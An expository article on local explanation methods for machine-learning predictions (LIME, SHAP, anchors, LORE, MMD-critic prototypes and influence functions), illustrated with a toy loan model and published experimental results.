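# Explaining single predictions with rules, prototypes and influential training examples

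## What a feature score tells a user, and what it leaves out

A local explanation describes why a machine-learning model gave one output, such as the refusal of a loan application, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves overall. People ask for both because they cannot understand many modern models by inspecting them. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) calls such models black boxes and gives as examples deep neural networks and ensembles, which combine the outputs of many simpler models.

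A local explanation is usually a set of feature scores. A feature is one component of the input, such as an applicant's income, a word in a review or a patch of a photograph, and its score measures how much it pushed the prediction up or down. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes such scores as one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users. From about 2016, researchers also proposed explaining a prediction with an if-then rule that is enough to determine the prediction, with representative and unrepresentative examples, or with the training examples most responsible for it. The case for these alternatives rests on what a list of scores leaves out.

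### LIME, SHAP and the DARPA programme

Research on explanation is decades old, but between 2016 and 2021 it gained the tools and funding of a distinct field.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining any classifier without looking inside it. LIME treats the input as a set of components that can be on or off (words present or absent, image patches visible or greyed out). It switches off random subsets of them and runs the model f on each altered input z. Then it fits a linear formula g to the outputs by minimising the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where the weight π(z) shrinks as z moves away from the original input. It also keeps the number of components in g small enough for a person to read. The coefficients of g are the explanation. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache get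 positive coefficients and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one, and a doctor can compare that list with what is known about flu.

A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all approximate a model's output as a base value plus one number per feature. They proved that only one choice of numbers satisfies three conditions. The numbers must add up exactly to the output. A feature that is missing from the input must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score must not fall. These numbers are Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. Lundberg and Lee used the name SHAP for this use of Shapley values and for a family of methods that approximate them.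 LIME's usual settings do not produce Shapley values.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, provided the money. It formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives two aims: to produce more explainable models without losing predictive accuracy, and to enable people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes eleven teams that built explainable systems and another that studied the psychology of explanation. It cites LIME as an example of one of the programme's three strategies, which was to infer an explainable model from a black box by experimenting on it.

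The programme's manager, David Gunning, had briefed bidders in August 2016. Gunning's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), list six questions a user might ask a system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" Feature scores answer the first of these but are much less help with the other two, and a very small model is enough to show the reason.

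### A loan model with three features

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and (no past default or a guarantor). The three features are independent, and each is equally likely to be true or false. The model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Half of all applicants have a high income, and three quarters have no past default, a guarantor, or both, so the model's average output is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.

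The applicant has a high income, no past default and no guarantor. The model approves, so its output is 1. SHAP divides the difference between 1 and the average, which is 5/8, among the three features.

To compute Shapley values, we reveal the applicant's features one at a time and record how the expected output changes. Suppose income comes first. The approval rate is 3/8 overall and 3/4 among people with a high income, so income contributes 3/4 − 3/8 = 3/8. The missing guarantor comes next. Among people with a high income and no guarantor, the rate drops to 1/2, a contribution of −1/4. Adding the clean record last raises the output from 1/2 to 1, a contribution of 1/2. A different order gives different numbers, and there is no reason to favour one order, so each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all six.

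| Order in which the features become known | High income | No default | No guarantor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| income, default, guarantor | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| income, guarantor, default | 3/8 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| default, income, guarantor | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| default, guarantor, income | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| guarantor, income, default | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/8 |
| guarantor, default, income | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/8 |
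| Average (the Shapley score) | 10/24 | 7/24 | −2/24 |

The scores sum to 15/24, or 5/8, as they must. The general formula for n features is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output when an analyst knows only the features in S. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

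When features are correlated, v(S) has more than one reasonable definition, because an analyst can fill in the unknown features from the whole population or only from people who match the applicant on the known ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent. The loan model's features are independent, so the choice of definition doesn't explain what the scores leave out.

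### What is missing from the scores

Suppose a second applicant has the same high income and clean record, and also has a guarantor. The model approves this applicant too, but the score for "no default" falls from 7/24 to 2/24, less than a third of its earlier value, because the guarantor would have secured the loan even with a default on file. (Income gets 11/24 and the guarantor 2/24.) Nothing in the first applicant's scores shows when they stop applying to other people.

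Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, call this problem unclear coverage in *Anchors* (2018). An explanation can be faithful near one input and still leave the user with no idea which other inputs it applies to. Their example is a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in a review that contains "not bad", and a reader who applies that to "not good" will predict the wrong thing. They had made the same complaint in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), using a model that predicts salaries. They had never promised more than local accuracy, and the original LIME paper already warned that features can matter around one input and not overall.

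Feature scores also don't show whether some of the facts would have been enough to settle the result. In the loan model, a high income and a clean record guarantee approval with or without a guarantor, but a user cannot work this out from the scores 10/24, 7/24 and −2/24. A different model could produce the same scores with a plain points formula that starts at 3/8 and then, for each feature, adds that feature's score if an applicant matches the original one and subtracts it if not. This formula has the same average output, gives the original applicant the same output of 1, and yields the same three Shapley scores. Yet no two facts settle its output, because the remaining feature always changes it.

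The −2/24 for the missing guarantor is the most likely of the three scores to mislead. A guarantor would change nothing for this applicant, who might reasonably read the score as advice to find one. The score is a correct average over states of partial knowledge, but the table shows that only the orders in which the guarantor's absence becomes known before the clean record contribute to it.

The scores also don't show which training data the model learned its rule from. One bank's records might contain thousands of defaulters who had guarantors and repaid, while another's might contain five, or one clerk's typing error. If training produces the same function at both banks, and both use the same population for the averages, the scores will be identical. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy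 on held-out data. LIME usefully revealed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". It relied on "Posting" because the word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Those figures describe the training set and can't be worked out from LIME's weights.

### Three other formats

A rule addresses sufficiency directly. For the loan applicant, the rule could be "if income is high and there is no past default, approve", which applies to one in four possible applicants and is right for all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues call such a rule an anchor and find it by querying the model on many altered inputs. An anchor also addresses the coverage problem, because its conditions show which cases it covers.

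Examples can also convey coverage, by showing which cases belong together. A prototype is a real example that stands for many others, and a criticism is one that the prototypes represent badly. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argued in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that people need to see both, and built MMD-critic to select them. For the loan model, the prototype for two thirds of all approvals could be an approved applicant with a high income and a clean record, shown next to a criticism, such as an approved applicant with a past default and a guarantor.

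A method can show where a prediction came from by ranking the training examples by their effect on it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a formula from statistics to this task. It estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the idea to text and explains that a positive score means the model would be less confident in this prediction without the example, while a negative score means it would be more confident. The top example on the loan applicant's list might be an old loan to another high earner with a clean record and no guarantor, who repaid it.

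These formats do not all explain the same thing, which makes them harder to compare. Feature scores and anchors describe a trained model. If the bank replaced its model with one that approved everybody, both would change. Prototypes usually describe a data set. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) note in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that most methods select prototypes without using a model, so the prototypes of the bank's applicants would stay the same. Prototypes of the approved applicants, as in the example above, depend on the model only because it determines who is approved. Some models are designed to use prototypes in making their predictions, and those prototypes do describe the model. Influential examples describe how training turned a data set into a model. They need not concern a single prediction, since Poché and colleagues observe that one can also ask which examples most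 affected the model as a whole.

A set of prototypes can summarize the data very well without giving any information about why the model approved a particular loan. Users who see an accurate list of influential examples may also still be unable to predict the model's next decision.

### Older roots

All three formats have precursors from before deep learning. Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks in the early 1990s, and the clearest forerunner of LIME and anchors is TREPAN, a 1996 algorithm from Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN queried a trained network as a black box and used the outputs to grow a decision tree that imitated it. When a query fixed only some of the features, TREPAN randomly sampled each of the others from that feature's own distribution in the training data. Anchors and many SHAP approximations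 use a similar method.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets with trees of at most 15 internal nodes. The trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. They were also more accurate than trees grown directly from the training data by C4.5, a standard algorithm of the time. On heart disease, the extracted tree was 81.8% accurate, compared with 71.0% for C4.5 and 84.5% for the network. But the tree is a global explanation, and a user looking at one prediction cannot tell whether it is among the 4% to 14% of cases where the tree and network disagree. Ribeiro and colleagues give this as a reason for explaining predictions one at a time.

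Explanation by example goes back to case-based reasoning, an approach to AI that solves new problems by adapting old solutions. In the standard cycle described by Poché and colleagues, the system retrieves the most similar past case, reuses its solution, revises that solution where it does not fit, and retains the result for future use. The system needs no separate explainer because it can show the user the case it retrieved. To explain a neural network in the same way, researchers have to decide what "similar" means. One early proposal measured the distance between cases in the network's last hidden layer instead of between their raw inputs, so that similarity would reflect what the network computes.

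The search for influential training data began in statistics. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how much each data point contributes to a fitted regression. Cook's distance, as the measure is now called, is how far the estimated coefficients move when an analyst deletes one point, scaled by the uncertainty of the estimates. It combines how badly the regression fits the point with how much the point's position lets it influence the fit. Both quantities are available from the original fit, so a statistician can calculate the exact effect of deleting any point from a linear regression without fitting the model again. There is no such shortcut for neural networks, so getting the same answer requires retraining or approximation.

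## The case for if-then rules: anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues published anchors in 2018 to fix a weakness in LIME, the method they had published two years earlier. They judge how well a person understands a model by whether that person can predict what it will do with inputs they have not seen, and they count only the predictions the person is confident about. Someone who often feels sure and is often wrong understands the model less well than someone who knows when to answer "I don't know". They require any explanation to give people a high share of correct answers among their confident predictions.

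LIME makes that hard because it doesn't make clear which inputs its explanation covers or how good its approximation is. A user could apply the weights only to inputs close enough to the original, but nobody knows which distance measure or cutoff to use, and the user would still have to add up the weights in their head. So people guess, and may apply what they learned from a "not bad" review to one that contains "not good".

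An anchor for the first review is "if 'not' and 'bad' both appear, predict positive". For a review containing "not good", the anchor is "if 'not' and 'good' both appear, predict negative". Anyone can quickly check whether a third review contains either pair of words. If it contains neither, the reader knows the rules give no basis for a prediction. The two rules also capture how "not" reverses the word after it, which a single weight for "not" can't do.

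### The definition

Let f be the model, x the input to explain and D the perturbation distribution, the recipe for generating altered inputs. A rule A is a list of conditions that are all true of x, and D(·|A) generates only altered inputs that satisfy A. The precision of the rule is

prec(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), for z drawn from D(·|A).

A rule is an anchor if prec(A) ≥ τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.95, which allows one exception in twenty.

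Nobody can compute this precision exactly for an arbitrary black box, because the number of possible altered inputs is usually far too large. The algorithm has to estimate it from a sample, so Ribeiro and colleagues settle for a probabilistic version:

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

They set δ at 0.05 to allow for the chance that an unrepresentative sample led the algorithm to accept the rule. The threshold τ separately allows for exceptions to the rule.

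Many rules can pass this test, including most that list every feature of x, but a rule that specific applies to almost nothing else. Among the rules that pass, Ribeiro and colleagues look for the one with the highest coverage, cov(A), which is the probability that an altered input drawn from D satisfies A. In their 2016 workshop paper, they had looked for the shortest rule instead. Short rules tend to cover more, but a rule with one condition that 1% of applicants meet covers fewer people than a rule with two independent conditions that each hold for half of them.

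Allowing exceptions can make an anchor uninformative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down what the model could be, and proves that an anchor with precision 1 always does so, however complicated the model. An anchor with any lower precision can be uninformative if the model might be a decision tree of unlimited size, but is informative if the tree's size is limited. Intuitively, a complicated enough model could have its exceptions anywhere inside the rule.

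### The search

An input with n features allows 2ⁿ rules of this kind, which is more than a billion for a thirty-word review. The algorithm can't test them all, so it builds rules up from the empty rule, which applies to every input. It forms candidates by adding one condition that is true of x, then has to find the most precise ones with as few runs of the model as possible. A fixed number of runs per candidate would be wasteful, because some candidates are clearly bad after ten runs and others are still nearly tied after a thousand.

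Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice among candidate rules as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each candidate rule is one machine, or arm. To pull the arm, the algorithm draws an altered input that satisfies the rule and runs the model on it. The reward is 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes, so the arm's average reward is the rule's precision. The goal is to find the best arm quickly, not to maximize the total reward along the way.

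The sampling method, KL-LUCB, comes from *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013). It keeps a confidence interval around each candidate rule's precision. At each step it samples the leader, which has the highest average so far, and the challenger, which has the highest upper limit among the other candidates. It stops when the challenger's upper limit is no more than a tolerance ε above the leader's lower limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's. Ribeiro and colleagues set ε at 0.1. They warn that in rare cases the method may need very many samples to separate two candidates, and suggest raising the tolerance or capping the number of samples.

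The "KL" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are:

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If the prediction stayed the same in a share p of n samples, the interval contains every value q for which n × kl(p, q) is at most β. β rises when the user demands more certainty or the algorithm has more candidates to compare. These intervals are narrow near 0 and 1, which suits a search for rules that are almost always right. Suppose a rule has kept the prediction in every sample so far, and take β = 3, which is about right for a single test at 95% confidence. The lower limit is then e^(−3/n), which passes 0.95 after 59 samples. Hoeffding's bound, an older method that Ribeiro and colleagues used in 2016, gives a lower limit of 1 − √(3/(2n)), which takes about 600 samples to reach 0.95. The real search needs more than 59 samples because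 its intervals must hold for many candidates over many steps.

The best candidate in a round may still fall short of τ. If τ lies inside the candidate's interval, the algorithm keeps sampling until the whole interval is above or below τ. A rule whose true precision is very close to τ can therefore need very many runs.

The algorithm uses beam search, which carries the ten best candidate rules into the next round and extends each of them, because a search that kept only one rule per round could never undo a bad first choice. When a rule passes the test and has the highest coverage so far, the algorithm records it. Adding conditions can't increase a rule's coverage, so the algorithm can discard every candidate that covers no more than the recorded rule. The search ends when no candidates remain. It usually finds a good rule, but it can miss the best one if that rule's early versions don't make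 the top ten.

### The search on the loan model

The loan model from the previous section approves applicants who have a high income and either no past default or a guarantor. The applicant has a high income, no past default and no guarantor, so the model approves the application. If D makes all eight combinations of the three features equally likely, we can calculate the precision and coverage of every candidate rule exactly.

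| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (empty) | 3/8 | 1 |
| high income | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| no default | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| no guarantor | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| high income, no default | 1 | 1/4 |
| high income, no guarantor | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| no default, no guarantor | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1 | 1/8 |

In the first round, no single condition reaches 0.95, so the algorithm keeps all three. In the second, "high income, no default" reaches the threshold with a coverage of 1/4. The only remaining candidate adds "no guarantor" and covers 1/8, so the algorithm discards it and stops. The applicant learns that a high income and no default were enough, which the Shapley scores could not show. The missing guarantor, which had a negative score, does not appear in the rule.

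The table also shows that an extra condition can lower a rule's precision. "High income" has a precision of 3/4, but "high income, no guarantor" has only 1/2, because the second rule leaves out the applicants whom a guarantor would have saved from rejection.

An anchor is one sufficient reason, and there may be others. An applicant with a high income, no default and a guarantor has two equally good anchors, "high income, no default" and "high income, guarantor", and the algorithm will return one or the other. The unreported reason matters more for a refused applicant with a low income, a default and no guarantor. The anchor is "low income", which has precision 1 and coverage 1/2, but "default, no guarantor" is also enough for a refusal. If the applicant takes the anchor as advice and finds a better-paid job, the bank will refuse again.

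A user who wants to understand the whole model needs several anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with submodular pick, a method from the LIME paper. It first takes the rule that covers the most cases, then repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most cases not yet covered. Because extra rules bring diminishing returns (a property called submodularity), this procedure is certain to cover at least 63% as many cases as the best possible set of the same size. On the loan model, it first picks "low income, refuse", which covers half of all applicants. "High income, no default, approve" brings the total to 3/4, "high income, guarantor, approve" brings it to 7/8, and "default, no guarantor, refuse" covers the rest.

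### Altered tables, texts and images

Precision and coverage are both averages over the perturbation distribution, so they depend on how a researcher builds that distribution. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the features that the rule fixes and copy the others from a random row of real data. This preserves the correlations among the copied features but not their correlations with the fixed ones. If a rule has the condition "relationship: husband", the perturbed rows will therefore include some husbands whose sex, copied from another row, is female.

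Anchors for tables also need cut-points for continuous features such as age. Alibi, an open-source library of explanation methods from the company Seldon, divides each of these features into bins that hold equal shares of the data. An anchor's condition on such a feature then covers everyone in the same bin as the person being explained. According to Alibi's documentation, these bins can make the precision threshold impossible to reach. Two applicants can fall into the same bin for every feature and still get different predictions, so even a rule that lists every feature may miss the threshold. Alibi then returns the rule anyway, and the user has to check its reported precision to notice.

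Ribeiro and colleagues used anchors to explain models that predicted income, rearrest after prison, and bad loans. One anchor for rearrest was that the person was male, black and unmarried, had one to five prior offences, and had not committed a crime against property. They concluded that the model would be unfair if a court used it for bail decisions, since race and gender were prominent in its anchors. In the lending data, a credit score of 649 or below was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For scores between 649 and 699, the anchor for a good loan also included the size of the loan.

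For text, the algorithm keeps the words in the rule and replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. "This movie is not bad" might become "That film was not bad". Alibi can instead replace words with a placeholder for an unknown word, or use a language model to fill the gaps with likely words. The choice affects what an anchor means, because the model being explained may treat a sentence full of placeholders very differently from a fluent one.

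Anchors are most awkward for images. Ribeiro and colleagues divide a photograph into patches of similar pixels, keep the patches in the rule and paste another photograph over the rest. When they did this to a picture that a network had labelled "beagle", the network still predicted "beagle" with more than 90% confidence when the dog had no legs, was underwater or had a human body. In the 2016 version, a similar test showed that a network could recognize a zebra without its head. These results help show what the networks ignore, but the composites look nothing like the photographs that the networks would process in use.

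The format works best when one short rule exposes a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a system that answers questions about photographs. They kept the photograph fixed and changed the question. For a picture of a dog, the anchor for the answer "dog" was the word "What". The system also answered "dog" when asked what floor was in the picture. A large weight on "What" would have suggested this fault, but the rule shows how widely it applies.

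### Results with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors against LIME on the income, rearrest and lending data. They used simulated users, which are programs that apply an explanation mechanically to new cases. For each data set they trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They then computed explanations for one part of the data and had the simulated users apply each one to another part.

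The simulated user of anchors makes a prediction only when the rule applies. It is less obvious how a person would use LIME, so Ribeiro and colleagues simulated two kinds of user. The naive user applies LIME's weights to every new case, while the tuned user applies them only when the linear formula gives a probability above a cutoff. The experimenters used the test data to choose a cutoff that would make the tuned user's average precision match that of anchors.

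| Data and model | Precision: anchors | Precision: naive LIME | Coverage: anchors | Coverage: tuned LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Income, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest, logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest, boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
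| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Lending, logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Lending, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Lending, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

Anchors were right 93% to 100% of the time, compared with 66% to 81% for naive LIME. Two of the anchor averages on the rearrest data fall below 95%, but this doesn't violate the guarantee, which applies to altered inputs, not to the real cases in the test set.

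The gap in precision exaggerates the advantage of anchors, because the naive user has to answer every case. An anchor applies to at most 29% of cases and, for the neural network on the rearrest data, to about one in ninety. Almost any method would look better if it could skip the hard cases. The comparison with the tuned user is fairer, and there the two methods are nearly even. At equal precision, LIME covers more cases in five of the nine rows and anchors cover more in four.

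Ribeiro and colleagues reply that no real person could use LIME in this way. The tuned user needed the test data to set its cutoff, and the right cutoff ranged from 67% to 91%, often varying widely between models trained on the same data. This is a good reply, but it bases the case for anchors on what people can do with the explanations rather than on what the explanations contain. Simulated users can't show what people can do, so Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a study with 26 people.

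Low coverage is less of a problem when the user sees a well-chosen set of rules. For the boosted trees on the rearrest data, one anchor covers 4.8% of cases on average, while ten chosen by submodular pick cover about half. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues found that two rules covered 65% of the income data and 81% of a set of hospital records. They added that those models behaved simply over much of their input space, which is ideal for anchors.

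### Limits that the inventors conceded

Anchors grow long when a prediction is close to the model's decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whom the income model placed above $50,000 with a probability of only 57%. Almost any change to his record would have reversed the prediction. His anchor needs nine of his twelve features: he is white, male, married, a husband, aged 29 to 37, a high school graduate, a blue-collar worker and American, with a low capital loss. It leaves out only his type of employer, capital gains and weekly hours. The rule applies to few other people, and he learns little from it except that his case was borderline. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that LIME may be more useful here. This is a large concession, since people who narrowly miss a loan often have the most reason to ask why. Anchors can also grow long for predictions of very rare classes.

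Alibi's documentation describes the opposite failure. If a bank approves 97% of all applications, the empty rule already passes the 95% threshold for every approved applicant. The explanation becomes "approve, whatever the application contains", which is accurate but useless.

Two anchors can also conflict when both apply to a new input but lead to different predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely because each anchor is precise and submodular pick favours rules with little overlap. If it happened, they suggested alerting the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reran their experiments and found conflicts for every data set and model.

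Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that perturbation distributions are hard to design. All methods that alter the input need changes that are realistic enough to reveal the model's behaviour and simple enough for a person to follow, and for some kinds of data nobody has found a good way to produce them. They considered their own image anchors somewhat useful individually but unsuitable for comparing one image with another. Complex outputs are also difficult to explain. For a system that translates English into Portuguese, they explained only why a particular word appeared in the translated sentence.

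### LORE: rules from a local decision tree

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, another method for finding local rules. LORE trains a small decision tree to imitate the model around one input and takes the rule from the tree, rather than testing rules directly on the model. It pairs each rule with the changes that would reverse the decision.

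It generates the training data for this tree with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. The algorithm starts with many copies of the input. In each of ten generations, it swaps feature values between pairs of copies, changes some values at random and keeps the fittest results. It runs twice, first favouring inputs that are close to the original and get the same decision, then inputs that are close but get the opposite decision. The two runs yield about 1,000 altered inputs, split evenly between the two decisions and concentrated around the boundary between them. Guidotti and colleagues argue that LIME's random changes produce too few samples in this region.

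*Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, a later version of the paper by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, gives an example in which a model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and no car. The applicant's path through the tree gives the rule "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, refuse". Four other paths end in approval. LORE counts the conditions on each path that the applicant fails to meet, and keeps the paths with the fewest. Two paths require one change (an income above 900, or a job as an employer) and the other two require two, so LORE reports the first pair.

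This helps with the refused applicant in the toy model whose anchor was "low income". If LORE's tree copies the toy model correctly, each path to approval requires two changes, a higher income and either a clean record or a guarantor. The applicant would learn that a higher income alone isn't enough. But a path through a tree can also include conditions that don't matter. If the tree happened to test for a guarantor first, every rule would mention the guarantor, even for applicants with a high income and a clean record.

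Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with anchors on three data sets and three types of model. LORE's rules consistently covered more cases and were more stable. To measure stability, they ran each method ten times on the same input and calculated the overlap between the features in the resulting rules, where 1 means identical sets. LORE scored higher in all nine comparisons. The gap was widest for a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, trained on German credit data (0.82 against 0.32), but it was only 0.01 or 0.02 in several other comparisons. Guidotti and colleagues described the two methods' precision as very similar in the 2018 paper, but acknowledged in the later version that anchors are more precise.

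LORE's main weakness is that its rules describe the tree, which may disagree with the model. An anchor always matches the model's prediction for the input it explains, but LORE's tree failed to do so in up to 10% of cases, depending on the data and the model. The advice on how to reverse a decision was much less reliable. When Guidotti and colleagues made the suggested changes and ran the model again, its decision matched the tree's prediction only 59% of the time on average. In the later version, the figure was 78% on the German credit data and 87% on data about defendants' risk of reoffending. An applicant who followed such advice would run a real risk of being refused again.

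### The cost of computing a rule

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues took a few seconds to a few minutes to find each anchor. Most of that time is spent running the model, so slower models take longer to explain. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) estimate in *MAnchors* that the total time grows in proportion to k × n log n × log(n/τ) × T, where k is the number of conditions in the final rule, n the number of features and T the time for one run of the model. The running times they measured for the original algorithm vary by a factor of almost 3,000.

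| Model and task | Anchors | MAnchors | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees, income | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 1.76× |
| Neural network, income | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 1.87× |
| Random forest, income | 8.51 s | 4.02 s | 2.11× |
| Random forest, film reviews | 32.10 s | 18.92 s | 1.69× |
| YOLOv8, images | 61.34 s | 31.91 s | 1.92× |
| Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 513.06 s | 58.70 s | 8.74× |

Computing time is no longer an obstacle for the boosted trees. But the original algorithm takes more than eight minutes to explain why Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model released in 2024, classified one short review as positive or negative.

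MAnchors saves time by reusing earlier rules. When it explains an input, it stores an unfinished version of the rule that has a precision of about 0.8 and still applies widely. For a new input, it takes the rule stored for the most similar earlier input and swaps in the closest matching features, so a rule about the word "best" might become one about "nice". It then adds conditions until the rule reaches the usual threshold. With Llama, this cut the number of samples by 87%, but the rules became slightly worse. Their average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, and their average length rose from 4.3 conditions to 5.4. Yu and colleagues also set δ at 0.6, which by their definition requires only 40% confidence that a rule meets the threshold, compared with 95% in the 2018 experiments. A stricter setting would take longer.

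For tables, it is faster to avoid a separate search for each input. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) trains one shallow decision tree to imitate the whole model, much as TREPAN did in 1996, and looks up each person's rule in that tree. On 100 people from the income data, this took 0.009 to 0.016 seconds per rule, compared with about 0.3 seconds for an anchor, excluding the initial setup for both methods.

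REASONX's rules also had higher average precision (0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.89 to 0.93 for anchors) and coverage (0.51 to 0.69, compared with 0.17 to 0.23). But these averages include only the people for whom REASONX produced a rule. It produced none for 8% to 30% of people, because the tree disagreed with the model or was not confident enough, while the anchors algorithm produced a rule for everyone. The people without a rule are probably the harder cases, so the comparison favors REASONX. REASONX also handles only tabular data, so it can't help with language models, where anchors are slowest.

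## The case for prototypes and criticisms

A rule describes a model by its conditions, but people often decide by comparing a new case with cases they remember. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, cite research on the fire service, where skilled decision makers match a new situation to a typical one and do what usually works there. They argue that algorithms should present their output in a form that suits this way of deciding.

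A case is more useful when the reader knows which of its features matter. For example, two people with the same taste in horror films can advise each other on them even if they disagree about cartoons. The Bayesian Case Model therefore sorts data into clusters and describes each cluster by one real example, its prototype, and a short list of defining features. It grouped some recipes into a chili cluster, with a "Generic Chili Recipe" as the prototype and beer, chili powder and tomato as the defining ingredients. In a test, 24 people assigned new recipes to the right cluster 85.9% of the time when they saw each prototype's ingredients, and 71.3% when they saw the top ingredients from a standard topic model.

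Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) also argue that typical cases can mislead because people overgeneralize. Someone who sees only prototypes of a billion images will learn what the majority look like, and may assume that the rest look the same. In the loan example, a clerk who sees only approved applicants with high incomes and clean records might conclude that the bank never lends to anyone with a past default. A criticism, such as the approved applicant with a default and a guarantor, corrects that mistake.

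MMD-critic, the method they built to find such exceptions, produced intuitive results on photographs. For two breeds of dog, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture and pictures of dogs in motion or in costumes. Bodria and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR, a collection of small labelled photographs. The criticisms for the "plane" class showed planes on a white background or with unusual shapes. The researchers concluded from this that most planes in CIFAR are passenger aircraft in the sky. A developer who learned this could check whether a classifier trained on CIFAR recognizes planes partly by the sky behind them.

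### How MMD-critic chooses its examples

MMD-critic looks for a small set of prototypes that resembles the whole data set. It needs a measure of how similar two examples are, called a kernel and written k(a, b). A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. For data points x₁ to xₙ and a set S of m prototypes, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is

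MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, s) + (1/m²) Σ k(s, t),

where i and j run over the data and s and t over the prototypes. The first term is the average similarity within the data, which is the same whatever the prototypes are. The second rewards prototypes that resemble many data points, and the third penalizes prototypes that resemble one another. MMD-critic looks for the set with the lowest total.

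The name comes from another way of defining the same quantity. The kernel determines a family of functions. For each function, an analyst could compare its mean over the data with its mean over the prototypes, and the discrepancy is the largest gap that any function in the family produces. Apart from a scaling factor, the function with the largest gap is the witness function:

f(x) = (average similarity of x to the data) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes).

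The function f is positive where the prototypes underrepresent the data and negative where they overrepresent it. Lloyd and Ghahramani had used f in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* (2015) to find where a statistical model misrepresents the data. Kim and colleagues replace the model with the set of prototypes, S, and choose as criticisms the data points outside S where f is largest in absolute value.

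The data 1, 2, 3 and 10 illustrate the calculation with the kernel k(a, b) = max(0, 1 − |a − b|/2). Values one apart, such as 1 and 2, have a similarity of 0.5, and values two or more apart have a similarity of 0. The average similarity over all pairs, including each value with itself, is 0.375. If 2 is the only prototype, its average similarity to the data is 0.5 and its similarity to itself is 1, so the squared discrepancy is 0.375 − 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 0.375.

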